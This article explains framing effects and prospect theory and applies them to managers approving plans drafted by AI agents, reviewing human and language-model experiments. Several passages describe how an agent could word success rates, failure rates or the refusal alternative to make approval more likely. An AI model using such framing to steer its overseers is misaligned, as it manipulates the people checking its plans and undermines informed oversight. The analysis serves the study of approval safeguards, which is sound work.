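# How gain, loss and risk framing affect approval of proposed plans

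## What framing is and how people value risky outcomes

In decision-making research, framing means choosing one of several ways to describe the same facts. A framing effect occurs when people choose differently depending on the description. For example, a shop can label ground beef as 80% lean or 20% fat, and an examiner can report that a candidate solved half the questions or failed half of them. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, traces the experimental work to the early 1980s and says that hundreds of papers report the effect.

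In the approval decisions discussed here, a proposer puts forward and describes a plan, and an approver accepts or refuses it. The proposer may be a colleague, a contractor or an AI agent, which is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and calling other software. In each case, the approver decides largely based on the proposer's own description of the plan.

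Suppose an AI agent proposes moving a hospital's booking system on Saturday night, and a manager must approve or reject the plan. The move has a 97% chance of working, which would save 1,000 staff-hours over the year, and a 3% chance of failing, which would lose 4,000 staff-hours.

### Equivalent wordings and selective emphasis

A frame is one of several ways of describing the same outcomes. The agent can write that the move has a 97% chance of working or a 3% chance of failing. These descriptions are equivalent because a reader can deduce either one from the other. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) use the term "invariance" for the principle that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same preference. Under this principle, a manager who would approve the move when told it has a 97% chance of working should also approve it when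 told it has a 3% chance of failing.

Invariance requires a manager to give the same answer to both wordings, but it does not determine which answer is right. A cautious manager who refuses the move both times satisfies the principle, and so does a bolder one who accepts it both times.

Much of what people call framing is a change of emphasis rather than an equivalent rewording. Kühberger adopts this distinction from the political scientist James Druckman. A politician changes the emphasis, for example, by presenting government help for the poor as a humanitarian act or as a matter of public spending. Both may be accurate, but neither implies the other. *Framing Inequality as Advantage versus Disadvantage*, a systematic review of research on how people describe inequality, makes the same distinction between equivalent frames, which put identical information in different words, and emphasis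 frames, which differ in what the speaker communicates.

The hospital agent could also use emphasis, for example by spending a page on the 1,000 hours and leaving out the 3%. That would change the information the manager receives, so a manager who answered differently would not violate any principle of rational choice. In practice, this may well do more damage than any rewording. But it is a familiar problem, incomplete disclosure, and the manager can address it by asking for the missing facts. Equivalent rewording is stranger because it leaves out no facts that the manager could ask for.

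The distinction also matters for reading the literature, because a general statement that "framing works" may rest on either kind of evidence. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, in which about 60% used emphasis and only about 20% used equivalent descriptions.

The border is less clear than the definitions suggest. DeKay (2026) points out in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* that the standard experimental wordings mention what happens to some of the people at risk and leave the reader to infer the rest. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* rejects the idea that invariance is a general norm of rational behaviour.

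Equivalent descriptions also come in several kinds. Early results conflicted, and Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, argued that this was because researchers had run different sorts of experiment under one name. Their classification has three types:

- Risky-choice framing describes a safe option and a risky one by what people stand to gain or by what they stand to lose, and it affects willingness to take the risk.
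- Attribute framing describes one feature of one option positively or negatively, as with the 97% and the 3%, and it affects how people rate the option.
- Goal framing argues for an action by the benefit of taking it or by the cost of not taking it ("approve and save 1,000 hours", "refuse and forgo 1,000 hours"), and it affects how persuasive the message is.

### Expected value and prospect theory

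The simplest account of how people value a risky plan is expected value, in which they multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. For the hospital, this gives (0.97 × 1,000) − (0.03 × 4,000) = 970 − 120 = 850 staff-hours. A manager who went by expected value alone would approve the move, and would prefer it to any certain saving below 850 hours.

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, lets people depart from expected value. They can assign an outcome a utility that differs from its face value, so the second thousand hours may count for less than the first. The theory can therefore accommodate a manager who turns down a plan worth 850 hours on average but not, as Kühberger explains, a preference that reverses when the outcomes stay the same and only the wording changes.

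Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people actually choose. It differs from the standard account in two ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which they treat as zero, rather than by their total holdings. They also weight each outcome by a distorted version of its probability.

Most later work uses the version of prospect theory in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992). Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford with no special training in decision theory, for three one-hour sessions each. A computer displayed a gamble and a list of sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second list, with more closely spaced amounts, then narrowed down the sure amount that the student found as good as the gamble. From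 these amounts, and from further problems that mixed gains with losses, Tversky and Kahneman fitted two functions for each student and reported the medians.

The value function turns an outcome *x*, counted from the reference point, into a subjective value:

$$v(x) = x^{0.88} \ \text{ for } x \ge 0, \qquad v(x) = -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} \ \text{ for } x < 0$$

The exponent 0.88 makes each additional unit of gain or loss matter a little less than the one before, which is called diminishing sensitivity. The factor 2.25 makes a loss weigh a little more than twice as much as a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. The students' answers reflect this loss aversion. The median student wanted a possible win of 202 dollars before accepting a bet with an even chance of losing 100 dollars.

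The weighting function turns a stated probability *p* into a decision weight:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{c}}{\left(p^{c} + (1-p)^{c}\right)^{1/c}}, \qquad c = 0.61 \text{ for gains}, \quad c = 0.69 \text{ for losses}$$

If *c* were 1, the weight would equal the probability. When *c* is below 1, people overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning 100 dollars at 14 dollars and a 95% chance at only 78 dollars. Changes in probability near impossibility or certainty therefore affect people's valuations more than equal changes in the middle of the scale.

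Together, the two functions produce a pattern that 22 of the 25 students showed in full. They were cautious about likely gains and unlikely losses, and took risks when facing likely losses or unlikely gains. The hospital plan combines a likely gain with an unlikely loss, so the theory predicts that people will be cautious about both. The following calculation applies the median parameters to the plan, measuring hours as changes from the present.

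| Outcome | Hours | Value | Probability | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move works | +1,000 | 437 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 367 |
| Move fails | −4,000 | −3,327 | 0.03 | 0.081 | −269 |

The total is about 98, the same subjective value as a certain saving of roughly 180 hours. A manager with the median student's preferences would still approve the move if the alternative were to do nothing, but would prefer a certain saving of 200 hours.

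That figure deserves some caution. The curvature of the value function alone leaves the plan worth about 850 hours, loss aversion brings it down to about 710, and the weighting function accounts for the rest of the reduction. But Tversky and Kahneman claimed a reasonably good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and both of the hospital's probabilities lie outside that range. They warned that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or neglect it altogether. Their own results for such probabilities are uneven. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing 200 dollars as equal to a sure loss of 3 dollars, one and a half times the expected loss, and a 1% chance of losing 400 dollars as equal to a sure loss of 14 dollars, three and a half times the expected loss. These students were also considering gambles for themselves, in dollars, while the manager decides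 about other people's hours on behalf of an institution. So although the formulas are a good guide to the direction in which people depart from expected value, they are poor at predicting how a particular manager will treat a 3% chance of failure.

Tversky and Kahneman divided a choice into two phases. In the framing phase, a person forms a picture of the acts and outcomes, and in the valuation phase, they apply the two functions to that picture. Tversky and Kahneman had formulas only for the second phase and conceded that no formal theory of the first was available, so the frame is an input to the formulas. The table above counts hours from the present state. If a description led the manager to count from another level, different numbers would go into the value function, and the factor of 2.25 would fall on different hours. Prospect theory thus explains why gain and loss wordings might draw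 different answers. It doesn't explain why "97% works" and "3% fails" might do so, since both put the same numbers into the formulas, unless the word "fails" also changes the level from which people count.

### From wording to approval

The concern about plans that an AI system both makes and describes can now be put as an argument in four steps:

1. Equivalent descriptions change what people approve.
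2. The proposer chooses the description.
3. Approvers do not correct for that choice.
4. So approval partly reflects the wording and not the plan.

Most of the evidence for step 1 comes from experiments on choices about diseases, money or medical treatment, with no AI involved. Direct tests with AI proposers are few and recent, and how far the older results carry over has to be judged separately for each effect.

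Step 2 does not require the proposer to be deceptive, because any account of the hospital plan has to put some figure first and count from some baseline. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who defend using such choices to steer people toward better decisions, also start from the observation that framing is unavoidable and that somebody must therefore decide how to do it. An agent that writes its own requests for approval makes that decision in each request.

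The argument depends on step 3 as much as on step 1. A manager who noticed that the agent always quotes success rates, and converted each one into a failure rate before answering, would be largely protected against that wording. And if a proposer's choice of words were a reliable sign of how good the plan is, a manager who responded to it would be using evidence, and the wording would no longer be separate from the plan, as step 4 requires.

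How freely a proposer can word a plan depends on what the approver sees. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined the public documentation of 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026. All 21 involve the user in security decisions in some way. In 15, the user approves or rejects individual operations while the agent works. Sixteen let the user set boundaries, such as which directories the agent may open, and 14 let the user write rules about what the agent may do.

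The individual operations can be very small. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one request to refactor an authentication module can trigger dozens of approval prompts, one for each file write, shell command or call to another program's interface. Wang and colleagues say that this turns users into "OK-button machines". Some agents instead write out a whole plan and wait for approval before they start.

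The research on framing applies best to whole plans. The hospital proposal is one example, since it describes outcomes and probabilities in prose, and the agent could have worded any of them differently. When a prompt shows a single shell command, the approver can read the command itself, so the agent's wording matters only in any explanation that comes with it. The research applies even less to rules and boundaries that the user sets in advance, because the agent has not yet described a plan.

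## Choosing between a safe and a risky plan described as gains or as losses

The best-known framing experiment asks people to choose between two public-health programmes. Tversky and Kahneman published it in 1981, and researchers now call it the disease problem. Participants imagine that the United States is preparing for an unusual Asian disease, which experts expect to kill 600 people. They have to pick one of two programmes and treat the estimates as exact. One group reads:

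- Programme A: 200 people will be saved.
- Programme B: a 1/3 probability that all 600 will be saved, and a 2/3 probability that nobody will be.

A second group reads the same story with a different pair:

- Programme C: 400 people will die.
- Programme D: a 1/3 probability that nobody will die, and a 2/3 probability that all 600 will.

Programmes A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D, and all four leave 200 survivors on average. In the first group, 72% chose the sure programme, A. In the second group, 22% chose the sure programme, C, and 78% chose the gamble, D. Expected utility theory cannot account for this reversal, because only the wording changed.

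Prospect theory explains the reversal by the reference point people use. "Saved" leads them to compare outcomes with 600 deaths, so survivors are gains, while "die" leads them to compare outcomes with no deaths, so deaths are losses. The table applies the formulas and median parameters given earlier. Outcomes of zero add nothing to the scores.

| Programme | Outcome | Value | Weight | Score | Share choosing it |
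|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sure) | +200 | 106 | 1 | 106 | 72% |
| B (gamble) | +600 with probability 1/3 | 278 | 0.336 | 94 | 28% |
| C (sure) | −400 | −439 | 1 | −439 | 22% |
| D (gamble) | −600 with probability 2/3 | −627 | 0.564 | −353 | 78% |

Diminishing sensitivity accounts for most of the effect. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, and losing 600 feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400. Even with undistorted probabilities, A would score 106 to B's 93, and D would score −418 to C's −439. The loss aversion factor of 2.25 multiplies C and D alike, so loss aversion does not contribute to the effect here, although people often cite it as the cause. The median chooser treats the gamble as equal to 174 certain survivors when it is described as a gain and 287 when it is described as a loss.

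Another problem with the formulas, as Kühberger points out, is that they imply everyone will choose A and D, when about a quarter of each group did the opposite. The theory has no account of error, so it can't predict how many exceptions to expect.

### How large and how reliable the effect is

Researchers usually report the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in units of the standard deviation. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis pooled 230 effect sizes from 136 papers, with about 30,000 participants, and found an average of 0.31. The pool included both close copies of the disease problem and considerably different tasks. Steiger and Kühberger repeated and extended the analysis in 2018, this time correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print significant results and leave out the rest. They found a larger effect, 0.52, although such corrections normally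 shrink an estimate.

The better evidence comes from *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), a project that included every result regardless of outcome. In it, 36 teams, 27 in laboratories and nine online, ran the same 13 experiments on a total of 6,344 participants. Their version of the disease problem dropped the word "Asian" and named the participants' own country. The effect size was 0.60 and varied little between samples. A later survey that used the problem in 49 countries found almost the same effect, 0.612 on a closely related measure.

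An effect of 0.60 corresponds to roughly 64% of people choosing the sure option under one wording and 36% under the other. This 28-point gap is a little over half of the original 50. Kühberger also reports similar gaps of 22 points across more than 40 studies with disease-like problems and about 26 points in a 2022 experiment by DeKay and colleagues. That experiment varied the subject (human lives, money, animals or crops), the size of the outcomes, the probabilities and the layout, and the effect persisted through nearly all of these changes. Across studies, however, the average effect ranges from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on how researchers set up the task.

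Some studies find no clear framing effect. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) tested a version of this choice on 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020, when such choices filled the news. Respondents imagined running pandemic policy for their state, where ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week. They chose between two ways of loosening the rules, one with a certain result and one with a risky result. Responses to the gain and loss wordings differed by about 5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

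The details fit poorly with the idea that people resist framing when a choice is serious and familiar. Among the 134 respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID, the gap was about 20 points, though the group was too small to settle the matter. Gaines also collected 11 other estimates from 2020, and most were at least as large as the one from the 36 teams. His gain wording, unlike the original, described saving "200 of those 600 people", which made it easier to see that the two options were equal on average. He doubts that this explains the result, because answers to the loss wording differed more from the original results than answers to the gain wording did.

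People who make decisions for a living have also shown the effect, which is more useful evidence about approval. Kahneman later wrote that Tversky had found it among public-health officials, who responded with "embarrassed silence" when told their choices were inconsistent. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports four experiments in Norway with 1,337 professionals and employees. Financial advisers chose between pension investments, managers at a municipality and at a hospital chose between ways of handling layoffs, and a mixed group of employees and leaders considered a salary negotiation. All four groups took more risk under the loss wording. Deciding for a client or colleague made no consistent difference, although it might have made people calmer and more analytical.

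Mayiwar's participants answered both versions, one after the other in random order. The effect still appeared, even though they could easily have noticed that the two were the same problem. The choices were hypothetical, as in nearly all of this research. Kühberger and colleagues compared real with imaginary payoffs in 2002 and found the usual pattern only for the larger payoffs. With small sums, people chose the gamble under either wording.

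Kühberger concludes that numeracy, the ability to work with numbers, has only a small influence on the framing effect, even though a reader can work out one version from the other by subtracting 200 from 600. He cites a 2008 study by Ellen Peters and Irwin Levin as evidence. He also finds no consistent relation between the effect and thinking style. Having an organisation's most numerate staff approve plans is therefore unlikely to remove the effect on its own.

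### Whether the two versions mean the same thing

Everything so far assumes that readers take "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" as the same fact, but the psychologist David Mandel has argued that many do not. In ordinary speech a number often means "at least": a foreman who says a job needs three people does not rule out four. On that reading, programme A saves 200 people or more, which is better than a gamble that saves 200 on average. Under programme C, 400 or more die, which is worse than a gamble in which 400 die on average. Someone who reads the numbers this way and prefers A to B and D to C is choosing the better programme each time. These choices do not violate invariance, because on this reading A and C describe different outcomes.

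A related objection is that the gamble is described with both of its outcomes, while the sure option is described with only one, either the 200 or the 400. In 2010, Kühberger and Tanner tested how much this matters by removing parts of the gamble's description. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 1,119 participants in China in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*. In one scenario, a disease threatens 12 species of fish. The full gamble gives a 1/3 probability that all 12 survive and a 2/3 probability that none do. A second wording keeps only the 1/3 chance that all survive, and a third keeps only the 2/3 chance that none do. The loss versions leave out the corresponding parts. The table gives the share of people who chose the gamble.

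| What the gamble states | 2010, gain | 2010, loss | 2021, gain | 2021, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes | 30% | 61% | 44% | 65% |
| Only "all survive" or "all die" | 52% | 48% | 57% | 54% |
| Only "none survive" or "none die" | 23% | 78% | 31% | 76% |

Across their three studies, with 2,917 people in total, Zhou and colleagues estimated the framing effect at 0.46 for the classic wording, about zero for the second and 1.16 for the third, on a scale close to Cohen's d.

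The result in the second row is hard for prospect theory to explain. The part that the researchers removed has a value of zero and did not affect the calculation above, so the theory predicts the usual effect. Fuzzy-trace theory, which Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd proposed in 1991, predicts the observed result. It holds that people reduce numbers to the simplest gist that still separates the options. The classic gain version becomes "some people are saved" against "some are saved or none are", so people prefer the sure option. The loss version becomes "some people die" against "some die or none do", so they prefer the gamble. Without the zero outcome, both options in the gain version reduce to "some are saved", which gives no reason to prefer either.

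The gist account also predicts that people will pay little attention to the actual numbers. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a sure option that saved 10 children and a gamble with a 25% chance of saving every child in the group. Increasing the group from 32 to 48 children raised the gamble's average from 8 children saved, below the sure option, to 12, above it. Yet the share of people who chose the gamble rose only from 44% to 50% under the classic gain wording, and was 70% at both sizes under the loss wording. Switching between gain and loss wording had a larger effect, moving the share by 15 to 26 points.

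The evidence does not settle the dispute between the two theories. Zhou and colleagues say it would be unwise to reject prospect theory based on their results, and Kühberger describes a 2023 comparison of four models in which most people fitted a mixture of models. The "at least" reading is also consistent with the results in the table, because readers can imagine that some fish survive anyway when half of the gamble's description is missing.

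DeKay's 2026 paper supports the original interpretation with a direct test. It reports that the effect persists when the descriptions of both options are matched and complete, so ambiguity cannot fully explain it. But in earlier experiments, the effect disappeared when the description of the sure option was completed ("200 saved and 400 not saved"). It is still unclear why the results differ.

This dispute matters less to someone who approves plans than the literature suggests, because the proposer's wording affects the decision under either explanation. If Mandel is right, approvers are not irrational, but they believe that the safe plan saves more people than it does, or kills more, depending on the wording. The dispute does matter for the remedy. A proposer can easily prevent a misreading by writing that exactly 200 of the 600 will survive and the other 400 will die, whereas a difference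 in how people value gains and losses may persist even when the wording is clear.

### Language models that choose between plans

An organisation may have one language model draft a plan and another review it before a person sees the plan or the review. If gain and loss wording influences the reviewing model, its review would pass that influence on to the person.

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested this with four scenarios built like the disease problem, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each scenario appeared in both wordings. Before choosing, a model could open either none or up to two, three or four of seven information cards on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording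 than under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, most of these gaps are larger than the 28 points typical of people. Cards usually reduced them, though in GPT-4o-mini the gap was larger with four cards than with none. The cards may have narrowed the gaps by pushing the models towards the safe option rather than by making them less sensitive to wording. Most cards counted against the gamble, and the models nearly always opened the worst-case card when they could open three or four. Because the models already chose the safe option almost every time under gain wording, such a push would mainly change their choices under loss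 wording. The models also answered in one step without cards and in two steps with them, which may explain part of the initial drop when cards were introduced. Without cards, the size of the gap also differed by up to 50 points between paraphrases of the same scenarios.

The comparison with people is weaker still. Chandramouli and Gernand gave the four original scenarios to 198 students, who chose how many cards to open. Students who opened no card or one chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording, while those who opened more showed no clear difference. But every student read the outbreak and fund scenarios worded as gains, then the storm and wildfire scenarios worded as losses, so wording, topic and order changed together. Students also opened fewer cards as they went on. Chandramouli and Gernand say their results cannot show that reading more reduces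 the framing effect in people.

All six models answered without working through the problem first. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared such models with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of money gambles in several forms. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly chose the option with the higher expected value and were hardly affected by whether the gambles involved gains or losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were strongly affected. Among models with published weights, those trained in mathematical reasoning behaved like the reasoning models.

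More surprisingly, people in this study were less sensitive to gains and losses than the conversational models. This does not contradict the research above, because the scoring rule measures something else. Ge and colleagues count a chooser as consistent when a preference for one gamble under gains becomes an equally strong preference for the other under losses. This makes sense if the winnings turn into actual losses, since someone who follows expected value should then switch. But someone who takes the sure gain and gambles on the loss, as in the disease problem, would also count as consistent.

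The good result for reasoning models may not extend to the disease problem. Its two options have equal expected values, so a model that follows expected value has no basis for choosing between them, and wording might still affect its choice. Neither study tested reasoning models on such a problem. The studies also didn't examine how a model words a plan it proposes, or what a person does after reading it.

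### When the result applies to approving a plan

All of these experiments offer a safe option beside a risky one, as some requests for approval do. Suppose the hospital's agent proposes the Saturday move but also offers a small upgrade to the old system that would certainly save 200 staff-hours. When outcomes are counted from the present, the median manager narrowly prefers the upgrade, as before, valuing it at 106 and the move at 98.

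The agent could equally measure both plans against the 1,000 hours that the hospital could save. The upgrade then gives up 800 hours for certain, while the move has a 97% chance of giving up nothing and a 3% chance of falling 5,000 hours short. Now the upgrade scores −807 and the move −327, so the same manager chooses the move. These probabilities lie outside the range where Tversky and Kahneman trusted their formulas, so the size of the difference means little, but its direction is the same as in the disease problem.

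More often, the request contains one plan, which the manager can only approve or refuse. Refusing is a safe option if the manager knows what will follow, for example that the old system will run as before. The wording is then less likely to reverse the decision. Refusal scores 0 and the move scores 98 when outcomes are counted from the present, compared with −982 and −327 when they are counted from the 1,000 hours. The median manager approves under both wordings, but the second widens the margin and could persuade a more cautious manager.

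If the old system is close to breaking down, refusing the plan is also risky, possibly more so than approving it. A small risk in the safer option does not seem to matter much, since the framing effect remained when DeKay and colleagues replaced the sure option with a slightly risky one in 2022. These experiments do not cover choices where both options carry a large risk. They also do not cover cases where refusal only sends the agent back to write another plan, because nobody yet knows what that plan will offer.

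In a 2013 experiment by Kühberger and Gradl, people rated each option on its own instead of choosing between two. Gain or loss wording changed their ratings of the sure option but had little effect on their ratings of the gamble. If that holds for approvals, an agent that wants its risky plan accepted gains much more from how it describes the safe alternative, or what will happen if the manager says no, than from how it describes the plan itself. The description of that alternative would then be the part of the request that deserves the closest reading.

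## Describing one plan by its success rate or its failure rate

In the disease problem, readers choose between two programmes, one safer than the other. In attribute framing, they judge a single option, such as the Saturday move, which can be described as having a 97% chance of working or a 3% chance of failing. The option may seem better under one description than the other. Most requests for approval are of this kind, because the reader has to decide whether one plan is good enough.

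### How a label changes a rating

Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth published the standard demonstration of this kind of framing in 1988. Consumers rated ground beef labeled either "75% lean" or "25% fat" on scales such as good-tasting to bad-tasting and greasy to greaseless. Those who saw the "75% lean" label rated the beef better, even on taste, though both labels describe only fat content. The difference in ratings shrank when consumers also ate some of the beef.

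In a 1998 paper with Sandra Schneider, Levin and Gaeth explain such results by association. A positive label makes readers think of favourable things and a negative label makes them think of unfavourable ones, and they judge the whole by those associations. "Lean" suggests health and quality, while "fat" suggests grease. Similarly, "97% works" might lead the manager to picture staff using the new booking system, and "3% fails" to picture patients who cannot book. Even if the manager works out one figure from the other, the picture that goes with it may not come to mind.

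This account covers a case that prospect theory leaves unexplained. It predicts that a plan, whether risky or safe, will seem better when its proposer reports the success rate rather than the failure rate. It also suggests that direct knowledge of the plan will weaken the label's effect, as eating the beef did. Approvers rarely have such knowledge before they decide, though a trial run on a copy of the booking system could supply some. The account gives no measure of how strongly a word like "fails" will affect a particular reader. Another explanation is that readers infer something from the speaker's choice of label, in which case the same ratings could be reasonable.

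In medical experiments with a single treatment, Wilson and colleagues in 1987 and Theresa Marteau in 1989 found that people accept the treatment more readily when they read the chance of surviving than when they read the chance of dying. The best-known medical study is harder to interpret because it offers two treatments.

### Surgery or radiation for lung cancer

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many of 100 people would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would be dead.

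| Of 100 people | Surgery, alive | Radiation, alive | Surgery, dead | Radiation, dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 | 32 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 | 66 | 78 |
| Share choosing it | 82% | 18% | 56% | 44% |

The shares cover 583 of the 1,153 respondents and come from a 1986 account by Tversky and Kahneman. Tversky was one of the study's four authors. Other accounts give different shares, such as 75% and 58% for surgery, perhaps because they combine different groups. McNeil and colleagues also found that naming the treatments made surgery more attractive, as did giving life expectancies instead of survival rates.

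The framing effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or business students trained in statistics than among patients.

Survival wording made people more willing to accept surgery, which kills 10 of 100 patients immediately. Gain wording had made people less willing to take a risk in the disease problem. The two results conflict only if surgery counts as the risky option and radiation as the safe one. Radiation is safe during treatment, but 78 of 100 patients die within five years, compared with 66 after surgery, so neither treatment has a certain outcome like that of the programme that saves 200 people.

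According to Tversky and Kahneman, the effect runs in this direction because cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising immediate survival from 90% to 100%. Prospect theory's value function predicts the same direction if readers treat the figures as numbers of people. The next table applies that function's exponent of 0.88 to each treatment's advantage. It leaves out the loss aversion factor, which would multiply every figure for deaths by the same amount.

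| Advantage | Counted in survivors | Counted in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation, after treatment | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| Radiation, after one year | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Surgery, after five years | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Counting deaths instead of survivors makes both of radiation's advantages look larger and surgery's advantage look smaller. But this explanation assumes that respondents read the figures as numbers of patients. If they read them as their own chances, they would apply prospect theory's weighting function, which gives more weight to the step from 90% to certain survival (0.29) than to the step from a 10% risk of death to none (0.17). Radiation would then be favoured more under survival wording, whereas respondents actually favoured it more under mortality wording. Prospect theory is therefore compatible with the result but did not clearly predict it.

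### Whether respondents misread the death figures

In *Numbers do not add up!*, Macchi and Zulato (2021) propose a simpler cause. The death figures are cumulative, so the 32 deaths after one year include the 10 from the operation. A reader who takes each figure as a count of new deaths may add them up and get 108 deaths for surgery (10 + 32 + 66) and 101 for radiation (0 + 23 + 78). Radiation then looks better in the long run, although it is worse. The survival figures are not open to the same misreading, because the 68 people alive after a year are plainly some of the 90 who survived the operation.

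In their first study, 150 students in Milan read the original wordings. Among those who read survival figures, 81% chose surgery, compared with 20% of those who read death figures. The effect appeared among medical and statistics students as well as others. Several students remarked that the death figures added up to more than 100.

The second study compared the original format with one whose figures readers could correctly add together: 10 die during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years. Each of the 180 students read one version.

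| Format | Chose surgery, survival wording | Chose surgery, death wording |
|---|---|---|
| Original, cumulative | 64% | 22% |
| Figures that add up | 73% | 71% |

The effect disappeared once the death figures were clear. A third study gave 430 people death figures only. In the cumulative format, 52% thought the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% in each of two clearer formats. Of the 117 people who chose radiation in the cumulative format, 45% gave its long-term results as their reason, although those results are its weak point.

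This is strong evidence that misreading drove the choices in Milan, but misreading probably explains less of the original result. In 1982, 56% of those who read death figures still chose surgery, compared with only 17% to 22% in the three Milan studies, so a mistaken total cannot have led most of the original respondents to radiation. Woodhead (2006), in *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making*, also found a framing effect in both age groups when the figures gave outcomes for each interval separately, which leaves nothing to double-count. Earlier studies with that format disagreed, and Macchi and Zulato tested it only with death figures, so they could not measure a framing effect with it.

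Across later medical experiments, people were about one and a half times as likely to prefer surgery when they read survival figures as when they read mortality figures. The effect was less convincing in better-designed studies and in studies of actual decisions, and less obvious for immunisation and health habits. An approver's decision has real consequences, so the 26-point gap found in hypothetical choices in 1982 is more likely to overstate the effect on approval than to understate it.

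### Comparing a new plan with the present one

A proposer often describes a plan as an improvement on what an organisation already has. The proposer then gives success rates for both or failure rates for both, and the failure rates can be more persuasive. Clinical trials raise the same problem because they compare a new treatment with an old one.

Perneger and Agoritsas (2011), in *Doctors and Patients' Susceptibility to Framing Bias*, surveyed 1,431 doctors and 1,121 recently hospitalised patients about an imaginary trial. The new drug in this trial saved more lives than the old one but caused more digestive side effects. Respondents compared the drugs after reading one of four descriptions, which the researchers assigned at random:

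- Survival was 96% with the new drug and 94% with the old.
- Mortality was 4% with the new drug and 6% with the old.
- The new drug reduced mortality by a third.
- All three of these statements appeared together.

The wording biased doctors and patients to a similar degree. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) reports that the combined description produced the most accurate decisions. But Perneger and Agoritsas defined readers of that description as fully informed and judged the other participants' answers against theirs. The study therefore shows which single format comes closest to the combined one, but not whether the combined one leads to correct decisions.

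The same difference of two percentage points looks small beside a survival rate of 94% and large beside a mortality rate of 6%. Suppose that the hospital's present system runs without an outage on 94% of weekends and the new one would do so on 96%. An agent that wants approval would do better to report that outages would fall from 6% of weekends to 4%. When it describes only the move to the new system, with nothing to compare it to, the associative account implies that it would do better to report a 97% chance of success. A manager who distrusts only positive wording would therefore miss some of the most effective descriptions, because an agent can also make approval more likely by reporting the failures its plan would prevent.

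Giving both figures may not remove the framing effect, because readers may not weigh them equally. Mazur and Hickam (1990), in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, presented the lung-cancer data as survival and mortality together, without naming the disease or the treatments. Patients given figures for one month, one year and five years preferred the treatment that mortality figures alone would have favoured. When the figures covered six points in time, both patients and physicians preferred the treatment that survival figures had favoured in earlier studies. So even when a proposal includes both figures, the number of points in time it covers can affect the choice.

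### Language models that advise on a plan

Someone deciding whether to approve a plan may ask a language model for advice and repeat the proposer's wording. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested how much this wording changes the advice. They used 240 scenarios, 60 each on health, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one, a person is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup.

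Each scenario appeared with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome, and each probability appeared in three wordings. These gave the chance that the action would lead to a good outcome (gain), the chance that it would not (loss), or the probability of a positive outcome (neutral). The researchers gave seven models the resulting 2,880 prompts one at a time, so that no model saw two versions together. The models answered yes, no or uncertain, and scored the risk of the action from 1 to 5.

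Zhang and colleagues grouped answers by model, scenario and probability, and obtained valid answers to all three wordings in 6,644 groups. The recommendation differed between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of these groups, but it reversed from yes to no, or no to yes, in only 0.63%.

| Model | Recommendation changed | Yes and no reversed | Extra risk score under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% | 0.73 |
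| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.20 |
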